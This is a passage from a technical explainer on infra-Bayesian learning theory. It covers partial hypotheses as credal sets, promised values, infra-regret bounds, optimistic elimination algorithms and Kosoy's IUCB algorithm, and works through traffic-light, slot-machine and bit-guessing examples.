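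The failure she describes doesn't always happen. If the odd bits are fair tosses under every hypothesis, each odd bit multiplies all the likelihoods by the same factor, and the agent learns about the even bits normally. The failure arises when hypotheses that differ about the even bits also differ about the odd ones, as in the two-bit example. But even an agent that learns the even bits correctly can make bad decisions about the odd ones. If someone offers it slightly better than even odds on each odd bit, it accepts because the bet has positive expected value under the mixture, and it can go on losing, like Bob against Omega. An agent that uses M declines, because a bet on an odd bit has a negative lower expectation under M.

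### Stronger and weaker hypotheses

A hypothesis M is stronger than M′ if M(a) is contained in M′(a) for every action a. Every environment that satisfies M then also satisfies M′. A minimum over a smaller set cannot be lower, so V(M) is at least V(M′). For example, a machine whose left lever always pays with chance 0.7 satisfies the hypothesis that fixes this chance at 0.7, the one that allows 0.6 to 0.8, and the one that allows 0.5 to 1. If all three leave the right lever open, their promised values are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

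The weakest hypothesis allows every distribution for every action. Every environment satisfies it, but it guarantees only the reward that some action earns regardless of the outcome, which is often 0. A stronger hypothesis guarantees no more than a weaker one if the added constraints are on things that don't affect rewards.

An environment can also satisfy two hypotheses when neither is stronger than the other, and their combination may guarantee more reward than either does alone. Suppose each round produces bits x and y, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing whether they match. One hypothesis requires x to be 1 and leaves y open, and another requires y to be 1 and leaves x open. Each guarantees a reward of only 0, because the open bit can make either guess wrong. An environment that satisfies both hypotheses must satisfy their intersection, which guarantees a reward of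 1 because the bits always match. For the agent to have that guarantee, the designer must include the intersection as a separate hypothesis in the class H.

Kosoy compares the intersection of credal sets to "and" in logic, and their convex hull (the smallest convex set containing them) to "or." The comparison is imperfect because the convex hull of M₀ and M₁ allows everything, so an environment that tosses a fair coin satisfies "M₀ or M₁" without satisfying either one.

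### Traffic lights

Kosoy illustrates the definition with a small city. One road runs from a residential neighborhood to the beach and another to the cinema. A third road crosses each of them once, at a junction with traffic lights. Each day the agent sets four durations, the green and red times for the beach road at one junction and for the cinema road at the other. The third road's light is red while the other road's light is green. The agent then observes how many trips people made on each road.

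The probability that a driver meets a red light is the fraction of time the light is red, and a driver who meets one waits half its length on average. If beach drivers get g seconds of green and r seconds of red, they wait r²/(2(g + r)) seconds on average, and drivers crossing their road wait g²/(2(g + r)). The model ignores queues. Kosoy's reward is minus the total waiting time. If each road carries at most 1,000 trips a day and g and r are each between 20 and 100 seconds, total waiting cannot exceed 100,000 seconds a day, so the reward can be put on a scale from 0 to 1 as 1 − (total waiting)/100,000.

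Each hypothesis fixes the expected number of trips on the crossing road and the expected total of beach and cinema trips. The agent knows neither value, so H contains one hypothesis for each possible pair of values. A hypothesis does not specify how the total splits between beach and cinema. Residents want a steady amount of leisure, but they choose where to go according to the weather, the films showing and the settings of the traffic lights, which they know before they leave. The hypothesis's credal set for each setting of the lights therefore contains every distribution with the two expected values it fixes.

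Suppose there are 50 crossing trips and 800 leisure trips. The best setting gives leisure drivers 40 seconds of green and 20 of red at both junctions. Expected waiting is 4,000 seconds however the leisure trips split between the beach and the cinema, so the promised value is 0.96. The agent could instead favor the beach by cutting the green light for cinema drivers to 20 seconds, which helps the crossing traffic. Expected waiting would then fall to about 3,580 seconds if all leisure drivers go to the beach, but rise to about 4,920 if they all go to the cinema.

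With the same numbers, the promised value rises as a hypothesis fixes more:

| What the hypothesis fixes | Best green/red for beach drivers (seconds) | Best green/red for cinema drivers (seconds) | Promised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20/20 | 20/20 | 0.80 |
| 50 expected crossing trips | 72/20 | 72/20 | 0.93 |
| Also 800 expected leisure trips | 40/20 | 40/20 | 0.96 |
| Also that all leisure trips go to the beach | 62/20 | 20/100 | 0.97 |

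In this example, most of the value comes from the two totals. Knowing the split as well would add only about 0.01.

The standard bandit models do not fit this city well. A stochastic bandit has a fixed distribution of outcomes for each action, but here the same settings can produce different traffic from one day to the next, and habits formed on earlier days can matter. An adversarial bandit lets rewards change arbitrarily between rounds and compares the agent with the best single action in hindsight. With infinitely many actions, however, its guarantees hold only if the reward depends on the action in some regular way, such as linearly. In the city the reward can jump, because drivers might all switch from the beach to the cinema when one light gets a second longer. Kosoy's model requires regularity only in how the credal sets depend on the action, but it compares the agent with a weaker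 benchmark, the promised value rather than the best action in hindsight.

Kosoy's claim that adversarial bandits are inapplicable here is slightly too strong, because the designer could restrict the agent to a finite grid of settings and run an adversarial bandit algorithm on those. The worst-case waiting time changes smoothly with the durations, so a fine grid contains a setting almost as good as the best one. But the usual regret bounds grow with the square root of the number of actions, and a grid with five-second steps has 17⁴, or 83,521, settings. The algorithm also wouldn't use the trip counts, from which the agent could learn the two totals directly.

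Kosoy's medical example has the same structure. Each month, a doctor chooses doses for a patient with three symptoms. Known formulas, with a few constants that differ between patients, give the chance of the first symptom and the chance of the third given the other two. The second symptom can depend on the patient's history in ways nobody understands, so the hypotheses leave it open.

### A hypothesis that is almost always right

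An environment that violates a hypothesis's constraints in even one round does not satisfy the hypothesis. In the bit-guessing example, an environment that produces a 1 in every hundredth round and a 0 otherwise does not satisfy M₀, which requires every bit to be 0. Yet an agent that relied on M₀ and always guessed 0 would earn 0.99 per round on average. In general, an agent that always plays the best action for M expects at least V(M) in every round where the constraints hold, so k exceptional rounds lower its guaranteed expected total by at most k times V(M).

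A learner also has to work out whether to rely on M₀, and each exception is evidence against it. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis permanently loses all its weight if it gave probability zero to what happened. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm uses a less severe updating rule. If the agent's overall forecast gave the bit 1 a probability of 1 percent and a 1 appears, M₀ loses about 99.5 percent of its weight but can regain weight later.

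If exceptions are improbable, a guarantee for M still nearly holds, because the environment behaves exactly like one that satisfies M until the first exception. If the chance of any exception within T rounds is at most δ, the agent's expected total reward can fall below the guaranteed amount by at most δT. This bound covers a rare accident, but it is useless when exceptions are certain to happen.

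The designer can also weaken the hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy do this by enlarging each credal set to include every distribution within a small distance of it, though their purpose is to cover an infinite class with finitely many hypotheses. An enlarged M₀ allows for small errors in every round, such as a 1 percent chance of a 1, but not for the hundredth round, when a 1 is certain. A credal set that contains both a certain 0 and a certain 1 also contains every probability in between, so weakening M₀ enough to cover that round reduces the promised value to 0. Exceptions that occur only with particular actions are easier to handle, since the hypothesis can leave the outcomes of those actions open and keep its constraints on the others.

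For exceptions scattered over time, a better solution is to change what counts as a round. Appel and Kosoy's framework allows an action to be a plan for a whole episode and an observation to be everything that happens during it. If an episode lasts 100 of the original rounds, the hypothesis "at most one 1 per episode" is satisfied and guarantees 0.99 per original round. But the agent then has a much larger set of actions and a hundredth as many rounds to learn from. The designer also has to choose in advance how many exceptions to allow per episode. A burst of 50 in one episode would violate this hypothesis too, and a hypothesis that allowed such bursts would guarantee only 0.5 per original round.

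## The guarantee, and how it differs from Bayesian optimality

An infra-Bayesian agent does not know in advance which of its partial hypotheses the environment satisfies. The central guarantee is that it can still earn, in the long run, at least the largest promised value among those that are satisfied. Appel and Kosoy state this in terms of regret against the promised value:

IR(π, M) = max over θ satisfying M of [T·V(M) − U(π, θ)],

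where U(π, θ) is again the expected total reward over T rounds. This quantity is the infra-regret of policy π on hypothesis M. The benchmark T·V(M) is the same for every θ, so the maximum comes from the environment in which the agent earns least, and infra-regret equals T·V(M) − L(π, M).

### From infra-regret to the guarantee

Suppose the true environment θ satisfies M. The maximum above then includes the gap for θ, so T·V(M) − U(π, θ) is at most IR(π, M). Rearranging and dividing by T gives

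U(π, θ)/T ≥ V(M) − IR(π, M)/T.

The guarantee holds simultaneously for every hypothesis the environment satisfies, and the agent doesn't need to know which ones those are. If infra-regret is at most R(T) on every M in H, the agent's expected reward per round is at least the largest promise of any satisfied hypothesis, minus R(T)/T. For example, if R(T) = 10√T, the shortfall is at most 0.1 per round at T = 10,000 and 0.01 at T = 1,000,000. The promises of hypotheses that the environment violates don't enter this bound, but those hypotheses can still make R(T) larger, because the policy must also do well in environments that would satisfy them.

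The two-bit example shows the difference from Bayesian learning. There the Bayesian agent ended up guessing y wrongly nine times in ten, because the hypothesis that was right about y was wrong about x. We can add a partial hypothesis M to H that requires y to be 1 with probability 0.9 and doesn't constrain x. The environment satisfies M, and V(M) is 0.9. The two original hypotheses can stay in H, but the environment satisfies neither, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which of them is nearer to the truth. Each guess of 0 lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.8, so if its infra-regret on M is at most R, it guesses 0 at most R/0.8 times on average. With R = 100 and T = 10,000, that is an average of at most 125 of the 10,000 guesses.

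The derivation is short because it assumes the hard part, a policy with low infra-regret on every hypothesis in H. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a simple policy of this kind for a finite set of actions. The agent plays whichever action has the highest average reward so far and occasionally tries the others, less and less often but without ever stopping. Suppose the environment satisfies M, and let a be an action whose worst expected reward is V(M). The occasional trials give the agent more and more observations of a, so the average reward from a will almost certainly end up at least V(M) or only slightly below it. The agent favors another action only while that action's average is higher. The environment may give that action high rewards for a time and then low ones, but the agent switches once the action's average drops, so the agent's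 overall average reward stays close to V(M) or above it.

This policy doesn't use H, and it has to try every action many times. Kosoy's traffic agent would have more than 80,000 actions even on a coarse grid. Hypotheses are useful because they let an agent learn about all its actions from the observations that a few of them produce.

### What the agent is sure to match

The guarantee concerns the promised value of M, which can be lower than what M's best action actually earns. Suppose that under M, the left lever of a slot machine pays with probability at least 0.7 and the right lever with any probability, so V(M) is 0.7. Suppose also that the true probabilities are 0.8 for the left lever and 0.75 for the right. An agent that always pulls the right lever earns an average of 0.75 per round, which meets the guarantee, but this is 0.05 less per round than a player who knows the true probabilities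 would earn. Over 100,000 rounds, the difference is 5,000 units of reward.

A policy with low infra-regret on M can behave this way. Suppose the agent pulls the right lever until its total reward falls more than √T below 0.7 per round played, then switches permanently to the left. When it switches, it is at most √T + 0.7 behind, and from then on the left lever yields at least 0.7 per round on average in any environment satisfying M. Its infra-regret on M is therefore at most √T + 0.7, which is about 0.01 per round at T = 10,000. On the actual machine, the right lever yields enough that the total almost never falls that far, so the agent almost always stays with the worse lever for all T rounds.

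A sharper hypothesis, M′, requires the left lever to pay with a probability of at least 0.8. The machine satisfies M′ too, and V(M′) is 0.8. The policy just described has infra-regret of about 0.1T on M′, because M′ allows the right lever to pay only about 0.7 per round, and the agent could then pull that lever in every round. The policy therefore does not learn the class once M′ is added. On the actual machine, any policy with infra-regret of at most R on M′ pulls the right lever at most 20R times on average, because each pull pays 0.05 less than V(M′). A hypothesis requiring a probability of at least 0.77 would limit the right lever to 60 percent of rounds in the long run, and one requiring at least 0.74 would not limit it at all, since the right lever already pays more than that.

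A designer who doesn't know the chances can include 202 hypotheses, one for each combination of a lever and a minimum chance of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. On any machine with fixed chances, one of the satisfied hypotheses then guarantees an expected payoff within 0.01 of the better lever's.

An agent can also meet the guarantee while playing an action that is worse whatever happens. *Performance guarantees* describes such a case, and the version here uses rewards chosen to fit the scale from 0 to 1. Each round shows the agent a bit. The agent receives 0.8 if the bit is 1, plus 0.2 if it plays action A. Action B adds nothing. Each hypothesis in H sets a minimum and a maximum probability of a 1, which are the same in every round and for both actions. The agent again plays B until the bits stop alternating, then switches permanently to A.

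If the bits alternate forever, the agent earns 0.4 per round, though playing A would have earned 0.6. But this environment satisfies only the hypothesis that allows any chance of a 1, from 0 to 1, and that hypothesis guarantees just 0.2. The policy also has infra-regret below 10 on every hypothesis in H, at every horizon. If a hypothesis requires the chance of a 1 to be at least 0.25, the pattern lasts at most eight rounds on average. If it allows a lower chance, an environment may be able to sustain the pattern much longer, but only by producing a 1 every second round. Those 1s alone earn the agent 0.4 per round, more than the hypothesis guarantees. An opponent with enough control over the bits to sustain the pattern would do more harm by making them all 0.

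A sharper hypothesis again removes the problem. We can group the rounds in pairs and add the hypothesis that the second bit of each pair is always 1. This hypothesis guarantees 0.6 per round, so an agent that earns 0.4 per round has infra-regret of 0.2T.

The added hypothesis can describe just part of the pattern. Suppose instead that the bit is 0 at every square-free position (one not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1) and 1 everywhere else, and that the agent plays B for as long as it sees this sequence. About 61 percent of positions are square-free, so the agent earns about 0.31 per round. *Performance guarantees* suggests a hypothesis that requires a 1 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves the other bits open. This hypothesis fixes only a third of the bits but guarantees about 0.47 per round. To earn that much, the agent has to play A in about 77 percent of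 rounds in the long run. If the hypothesis also covers the multiples of 25, that share rises to 87 percent.

According to the post, the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is that a class of hypotheses might be small enough for an agent to use and still contain, for every environment the agent is likely to meet, a hypothesis close enough to exclude such failures. The post leaves open whether any class achieves this, and there is no general result on how sharp the hypotheses need to be.

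### A prior over partial hypotheses

Give each hypothesis in H a prior weight ζ(M), and average infra-regret with these weights:

B(π) = Σ ζ(M) IR(π, M), summed over M in H.

The promised values don't depend on the policy, so the policy that minimizes B is the one that maximizes the weighted sum of worst-case rewards, Σ ζ(M) L(π, M). As with Bayesian regret, no term of the sum is negative, because in the worst environment satisfying M no policy can expect more than V(M) per round. The same argument as before therefore gives

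IR(π, M) ≤ B(π)/ζ(M).

This step works because infra-regret takes the worst environment for each hypothesis before averaging. On the slot machine above, the agent that stays with the right lever earns 0.05T more than the promise of M. If B included surpluses like this, they could cancel losses under other hypotheses, and a small B would not guarantee a small loss under any particular hypothesis.

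In an environment that satisfies M, the agent therefore earns at least V(M) − B/(ζ(M)T) per round on average. The Bayesian bound has the same form, but each of its weights covers a single environment. The main advantage over Bayesian optimality is that ζ(M) covers every environment that satisfies M, including environments that no computer could simulate. The drawback is that the benchmark is V(M) rather than the best that anyone could do in the true environment.

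The hypothesis that gives the best bound can change with the horizon. Suppose B is √T and the environment satisfies both M, with promised value 0.7 and weight 0.1, and M′, with promised value 0.8 and weight 0.01. At T = 10,000, the bound from M is 0.6, while the bound from M′ is negative and therefore useless. The two bounds are equal at T = 810,000, and at T = 100,000,000 they are 0.699 for M and 0.79 for M′. A vague hypothesis with a large weight can thus give a useful bound at a much shorter horizon than a sharper hypothesis with a small weight.

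The theorem about Bayes-optimal policies carries over with the same proof. If H is countable and learnable and every hypothesis has positive weight, the policies that minimize B learn H. But finding those policies is usually computationally intractable, so *Performance guarantees*, which notes the theorem, favors results that hold for every policy with low infra-regret.

The prior puts ordinary probabilities on partial hypotheses, even though such hypotheses are used because some things have no probabilities. One way to choose these probabilities is to start with a simplicity prior over complete descriptions of the world, most of them too complex for the agent to use. The designer then replaces each description with a partial hypothesis that the description satisfies and the agent can compute, and transfers the description's probability to it. A complex hypothesis gets a low probability,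 so the agent sacrifices less performance under other hypotheses to learn it quickly.

The bound B/ζ(M) is non-uniform, meaning it varies by hypothesis. A uniform bound is a single R(T) that holds for all of H. Appel and Kosoy prove uniform bounds and call a class learnable only if some algorithm keeps the largest infra-regret in the class below a constant times Tᵖ, for some p less than 1. *Performance guarantees* requires only that average infra-regret tends to zero on each hypothesis, however slowly.

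In an infinite class, an agent can learn every hypothesis even when there is no useful uniform bound on its infra-regret. Let the actions be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let Mₙ be the hypothesis that action n always gives reward 1, with the other actions' rewards unspecified. An agent can play action 1 until it gives a reward below 1, then action 2, and so on. If the environment satisfies Mₙ, the agent never gets past action n, so its infra-regret is at most n − 1 and it learns every hypothesis. But for any policy and any horizon T, some action is so unlikely to be tried within T steps that infra-regret on its hypothesis is almost T.

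The bound from the prior can be loose, as it is for the same class. With weights ζ(Mₙ) = 2⁻ⁿ, B is at most 1 for this policy, so the bound on infra-regret for Mₙ is 2ⁿ. For n = 10, the bound is 1,024, but the infra-regret is at most 9.

### Complete hypotheses as a special case

If every credal set M(a) contains a single distribution, only one environment satisfies M. V(M) is then the expected reward of the best action, and T·V(M) is what a player who knew the environment would earn. Infra-regret becomes ordinary regret, B becomes Bayesian regret, and the policy that minimizes B is Bayes-optimal. An environment with memory fits the same scheme if each round is long enough to contain everything the memory affects.

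An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore keep complete hypotheses alongside partial ones. If the combined class is learnable and one of the complete hypotheses is exactly true, the agent's average reward approaches the best possible, as in the classical theory. However, the hypotheses share the prior weight, so including more of them weakens the bound B/ζ for each. A class of environments that no classical agent can learn also remains unlearnable when each environment is written as a partial hypothesis.

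### Five standards compared

The example here is a slot machine whose right lever pays with probability 0.75, while its left lever alternates between probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 from round to round. The table compares five standards for an agent and gives the benchmark reward per round that each sets on this machine.

| Standard | Benchmark | Assumption | Conclusion | On this machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
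| Bayes-optimality | Highest reward averaged over the prior | None about the true environment | The policy is the best on average over the agent's own hypotheses | No figure |
| Regret in a realizable class | Best policy for the true environment | The true environment is in H, and H is learnable | Average reward approaches the best possible | 0.825 |
| Best fixed action in hindsight | The single action with the highest total over the rewards as they occurred | Finitely many actions; rewards may change arbitrarily | Average reward approaches that of the best single action | 0.80 |
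| Robust control with a known set | V(M) for one given M | The environment satisfies M | Expected reward is at least V(M) from the first round | 0.70, if M requires the left lever to pay with chance at least 0.7 |
| Infra-regret | Largest V(M) among satisfied hypotheses | The environment satisfies some M in H, and H is learnable | Average reward eventually reaches at least the benchmark | 0.75, if H has a hypothesis for every minimum chance on each lever |

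Bayes-optimality alone does not guarantee a figure for any particular machine. Such a figure follows only from the bound B/ζ(θ), which requires the true environment to have positive weight.

The realizable benchmark is the most demanding, because a player who knew the machine would pull the left lever when its chance is 0.9 and the right lever otherwise. Some researchers keep this benchmark when the truth is outside H and add a term to the regret bound proportional to both T and the distance between the truth and H. Appel and Kosoy object that this work usually requires H to contain a good approximation in every state of the environment, whereas realistic approximations tend to fail outside particular regions.

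Robust control uses the same maximin value as infra-regret, but the designer supplies the set, so the agent doesn't need to learn which hypothesis holds. Agents in robust reinforcement learning do learn, but according to Appel and Kosoy, most of that research assumes that each set is a ball around a central distribution and that the agent trains on data from the central distributions. These assumptions suit a robot that trains in a simulator and then works in a slightly different physical world, but not an agent that has to learn from the world directly or one whose simulator is too complex for any of its hypotheses to describe.

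The hindsight benchmark is higher than the infra-regret benchmark on this machine, 0.80 to 0.75, and it needs no hypotheses. But the infra-regret benchmark depends on H. Adding the hypothesis that the left lever pays 1.6 per pair of rounds on average would raise it to 0.80, and adding a full description of the alternation would raise it to 0.825. The infra-regret benchmark can also be the higher of the two. If an agent has to guess bits that alternate between 0 and 1, the best fixed guess is right half the time, but if H includes the hypothesis that the bits alternate, the infra-regret benchmark is a correct guess in every round.

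Hindsight regret can also mislead when the environment reacts to the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the agent always defects against an opponent who copies its previous move. It has no hindsight regret, because defecting was the better reply to every move that the opponent actually made. Yet it would have earned more over a long game by always cooperating, since the opponent would then have cooperated too. A hypothesis that covers a long episode and requires the opponent to copy the agent's last move promises almost the full reward of cooperation. Infra-regret on that hypothesis would expose the agent's mistake. (When actions have lasting effects, hindsight regret also faces severe lower bounds, which is why Appel and Kosoy avoid it.)

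### A different place for the credal set

In the comments on Gelb's 2025 sequence, a reader named Pathak wrote that he had expected credal sets to enter the definition of regret in another way. Classical theory asks for low regret either in every environment of a class or on average under a prior. Pathak suggested using a credal set K of priors over complete environments, and asking for a low value of

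max over ζ in K of Σ ζ(θ) Reg(π, θ).

This is the largest regret in the class if K contains every prior, and Bayesian regret if K contains only one, both standard notions. The definition is a natural way to express doubt about the prior. A commenter in the thread objected that it does not address non-realizability, which was the starting point of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the first post in the sequence. Pathak agreed and said that he had lost sight of the original goal.

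The reply is right, as the two-bit example shows. The Bayesian agent has small regret under each of its two hypotheses, because if one of them is true, it quickly learns which. Its regret is therefore small under every prior over the two, and so for every possible K. But in the true environment, it ends up earning 0.1 per round. The set K can represent any amount of doubt about the weights, but every prior in it assigns probability 1 to one of the two complete descriptions being exactly right.

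Enlarging the class until it contains the truth doesn't fix the proposal. Suppose an agent guesses one bit per round for T rounds, and the class contains every possible sequence of bits. A player who knows the sequence guesses right every time. If a fair coin produces the bits, any learner is right only half the time on average, so every policy has regret of at least T/2 on some sequence. If K contains every prior, then no policy can learn this class. If K contains only the prior that makes the bits fair coin tosses, every policy has the same average regret of T/2, so the definition gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

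Infra-regret avoids this by comparing the agent with someone who knows only M, whereas Pathak's formula compares it, in each environment, with someone who knows that environment completely. The hypothesis that leaves all the bits open guarantees no reward, so no policy has any infra-regret on it. If every second bit is 0, a hypothesis that specifies this and leaves the other bits open guarantees 0.5 per round. An agent can learn to earn that much without ever learning to predict the other bits.

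Pathak's idea is still useful when applied to priors over partial hypotheses. Kosoy mentioned in the same thread that one could replace the prior over partial hypotheses with a credal set of such priors. This keeps the protection against non-realizability because the hypotheses are still partial. If the set contains a single prior, the agent minimizes B. If it contains every prior over H, the agent minimizes its largest infra-regret across the hypotheses in H, which Appel and Kosoy's uniform bounds limit.

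## Learning by trusting the best promise not yet broken

The guarantee requires a policy with low infra-regret on every hypothesis in H. When H is finite and nothing is random, a simple policy achieves this, and the proof is only a few lines long.

### The proof for finitely many hypotheses

Suppose each hypothesis M gives every action a set M(a) of allowed outcomes, and an environment satisfies M if it only ever produces allowed outcomes. The promised value is then

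V(M) = max over a of min over o in M(a) of r(a, o).

In each round, the agent picks the hypothesis with the highest promised value among those that no outcome has yet contradicted, and plays that hypothesis's best action. It then observes the outcome and permanently discards every hypothesis that did not allow it.

Let M* be any hypothesis that the environment satisfies. The agent never discards M*, so the hypothesis M that it follows always has V(M) ≥ V(M*). If the reward in some round is below V(M*), it is also below V(M). Every outcome that M allows for its best action gives a reward of at least V(M), so this outcome contradicts M, and the agent discards M. Each such round removes at least one hypothesis other than M*, so there can be at most |H| − 1 of them, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. The agent loses at most 1 per round, so infra-regret on M* is at most |H| − 1 at every horizon.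 The proof requires no assumption about how the environment chooses among the allowed outcomes.

For example, suppose a machine has three levers, each of which can pay any amount from 0 to 1. Hypothesis M₁ requires lever A to pay at least 0.9 every time, M₂ requires lever B to pay at least 0.7, and M₃ requires lever C to pay at least 0.5. Each hypothesis puts no constraint on the other two levers. The actual machine satisfies only M₃.

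| Rounds | Hypothesis followed | Lever | Reward per round | Hypothesis discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | M₁ | A | 0.95 | None |
| 21 | M₁ | A | 0.2 | M₁ |
| 22 to 60 | M₂ | B | 0.75 | None |
| 61 | M₂ | B | 0.6 | M₂ |
| 62 onward | M₃ | C | At least 0.5 | None |

The proof allows for two rounds with rewards below 0.5, but only round 21 falls short, by 0.3. Round 61 contradicts M₂ but still yields more than M₃ guarantees. M₁ is false, but the agent did well by following it for 20 rounds and could have followed it forever without loss if lever A had kept yielding 0.95.

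### Why optimism works

The agent is pessimistic about the outcomes that a hypothesis leaves open, but optimistic about which hypothesis to follow. If it followed the hypothesis with the lowest promise instead, it would pull lever C from the start. If the machine satisfied all three hypotheses, the agent would never find out that lever A pays 0.9.

Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. Kosoy explains in her thesis that if an optimistic estimate is accurate, the agent is in the best case, and if it is inaccurate, the agent gains information that corrects it. UCB ("upper confidence bound"), the standard bandit algorithm described in the background section, works this way. With rewards from 0 to 1, it adds √(ln T / n) to the average reward of a lever pulled n times and pulls the lever with the highest total. At T = 10,000, this bonus is about 0.30 after 100 pulls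 and 0.06 after 2,500, so the algorithm is more optimistic about levers it has rarely pulled.

The elimination proof has an earlier counterpart for complete hypotheses. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) considers a finite class of deterministic environments that contains the true one. The agent follows the best policy for the most favorable environment that fits its observations so far, and chooses again when an observation contradicts that environment. After some point, the agent always acts optimally. Sunehag and Hutter also note that a Bayesian agent can fail to do this even if every environment has positive prior weight. The proof for partial hypotheses uses the same idea but replaces exact predictions with promised values.

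No policy can improve on |H| − 1 in general. For example, in the class from the previous section, each hypothesis is that one particular action always gives a reward of 1. With n such hypotheses, an agent that doesn't randomize may get 0 from the first n − 1 actions it tries. Pure prediction is easier. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) describes a forecaster that predicts bits by majority vote among the hypotheses not yet contradicted. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with 1,024 hypotheses it makes at most 10 mistakes. The forecaster sees the correct bit whatever it guessed, whereas an agent choosing actions sees only the reward from the action it chose, which may eliminate just one hypothesis.

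### What changes when outcomes are random

With random outcomes, one bad reward no longer contradicts a hypothesis. A lever that gives a reward of 1 with probability at least 0.7, and 0 otherwise, can still give 0 ten times in a row. Sunehag and Hutter deal with this for complete hypotheses by comparing likelihoods. Their agent discards a hypothesis once the probability it gave to the observed history falls below a fixed fraction of the highest probability that any hypothesis gave. With 11 hypotheses and a fraction of 0.001, the agent never discards the true one with probability at least 0.99.

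A partial hypothesis does not give the history a single probability, so the agent can't use this test directly. It also can't treat past rounds as samples from one fixed distribution, because the environment may use a different member of the credal set each time. But if the environment satisfies M and the agent plays M's best action, the expected reward in each round is at least V(M), whatever happened before. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the probability that the total reward over n such rounds falls more than c√n below n·V(M) is at most e^(−2c²), or about 1 in 3,000 for c = 2.

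The elimination rule therefore needs only a margin for bad luck. Let the agent follow the hypothesis with the highest promised value, and discard it when the total reward from following it for n rounds is more than √(n ln T) below n·V(M). By the inequality, the chance that the agent ever discards a given satisfied hypothesis is at most 1/T, and such an error costs at most T, so it adds at most 1 to the expected loss. If the agent makes no such error, it loses at most √(n ln T) + 1 while following any one hypothesis for n rounds. It follows at most |H| hypotheses over T rounds in total, and the square roots of |H| numbers that sum to T add up to at most √(|H|T). Therefore

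infra-regret ≤ √(|H| T ln T) + |H| + 1.

With three hypotheses, this bound is about 0.053 per round at T = 10,000 and 0.006 at T = 1,000,000. With a thousand hypotheses, it is still 0.12 per round at T = 1,000,000, and with infinitely many it gives no guarantee. A useful bound for a large class requires each observation to count against many hypotheses at once.

### Equations are easier to learn than inequalities

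Kosoy has described two deterministic toy models that show what kind of structure makes this possible. In the first, each hypothesis is a vector h in a space of D dimensions. It allows outcome o of action a exactly when F(a, o, h) = 0, where F is linear in h. The agent uses the elimination rule. When the reward falls short, the outcome contradicts the hypothesis the agent was following, so F(a, o, h) is not zero for that h. The remaining hypotheses all satisfy a linear equation that h does not, so they lie in a space with at least one dimension fewer. At most D rounds can therefore fall short, even if the class is infinite.

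For example, suppose the agent picks a setting a between 0 and 1 and then observes two nonnegative numbers, x and y, whose sum is at most 1. Its reward is x + y/2. Each hypothesis specifies numbers u and v and requires that x + y = u + va, but leaves open how the total splits between x and y. In the worst case x is 0 and the reward is (u + va)/2, so with the best choice of a, the promised value is half the larger of u and u + v. Suppose the true values are u = 0.4 and v = 0.2. Then choosing a = 1 guarantees a reward of at least 0.3.

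The agent might start with the hypothesis u = 0, v = 1, which promises 0.5 at a = 1. It plays that setting and observes x = 0 and y = 0.6, which eliminates every hypothesis in which u + v is not 0.6. The best remaining promise is again 0.5, from u = 1 and v = −0.4, at a = 0. The agent plays this and observes x = 0 and y = 0.4, so u must be 0.4 and v must be 0.2. From then on it plays a = 1 and earns at least 0.3 per round, without ever learning to predict how the total will split. Only the second round, with a reward of 0.2, earned less than 0.3.

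In the second model, actions and hypotheses are both unit vectors. Hypothesis h requires the reward for action a to be at least h·a, the cosine of the angle between them. The best action is a = h, which guarantees a reward of 1. If the reward had to equal h·a, an agent in n dimensions could work out h from n well-chosen actions. Because the reward only has to be at least h·a, the environment can give a reward of 0.99 for every action more than about 8 degrees from h. An agent that receives 0.99 then learns only that h is not within about 8 degrees of the action it tried.

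Ruling out every direction this way takes at least 23 trials in two dimensions, 200 in three and about 350 million in ten. The agent loses only 0.01 per trial, but in ten dimensions it may have to wait hundreds of millions of rounds before it can do better. An inequality may remove only a small patch of hypotheses, whereas an equation removes a whole dimension of them.

Earlier examples in which a lever pays with at least a certain probability also used inequalities. The inequalities caused no trouble there because there were only two levers, so an agent could try each many times. They become a problem when there are too many actions to try separately.

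### Imprecise linear bandits

Kosoy's thesis extends the first toy model to random outcomes, in a setting she calls imprecise linear bandits. She published a shorter version in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in July 2025. Both versions make four assumptions.

The first assumption is that each credal set depends only on the expected outcome. For every action, M specifies a convex set of allowed expected outcomes and allows every distribution whose expectation lies in it. If the agent repeats an action, the environment can change the distribution each time, but the average of the expectations stays in the set because the set is convex. The average observed outcome should therefore end up close to the set. A designer can make this assumption less restrictive by including extra quantities in the outcome. For example, if the outcome records both the reward and its square, a hypothesis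 can constrain the variance.

Second, linear equations must define the set of allowed expected outcomes, so the set is the part of a flat surface (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that lies inside the region of possible outcomes. Third, the reward must be a convex function of the outcome and must not change too quickly with it. Finally, each hypothesis must correspond to a vector in a D-dimensional space, and the W equations it imposes for each action must depend linearly on this vector.

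The traffic-light model fits these assumptions because each hypothesis specifies two expected totals. Ordinary linear bandits, in which the expected reward is a linear function of the action, are another special case. The assumptions exclude hypotheses that only set a minimum for the expected reward.

### The IUCB algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB ("imprecise UCB"), plays each action for many rounds before it reconsiders. It maintains a confidence set, which contains the hypotheses that still fit the evidence well enough and at first contains all of H. Each cycle has four steps:

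1. The agent picks the hypothesis in the confidence set with the highest promised value.
2. It plays that hypothesis's best action repeatedly and keeps track of the average outcome.
3. After τ rounds, it checks how far each hypothesis in the confidence set is from fitting this average exactly. It stops when the largest distance is at least 2(D + 1)η/√τ, where η is a tolerance chosen in advance.
4. It removes every hypothesis whose distance is more than η/√τ and starts the next cycle.

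Suppose we add random noise to the toy example with x and y, so that each hypothesis fixes only the expected sum. The agent plays a = 1 for 10,000 rounds and finds an average sum of 0.61. If the tolerance at that point is 0.03, it keeps the hypotheses in which u + v is between 0.58 and 0.64. On a graph of u against v, these form a narrow strip. A later cycle with a different setting rules out most of the strip, leaving a small patch.

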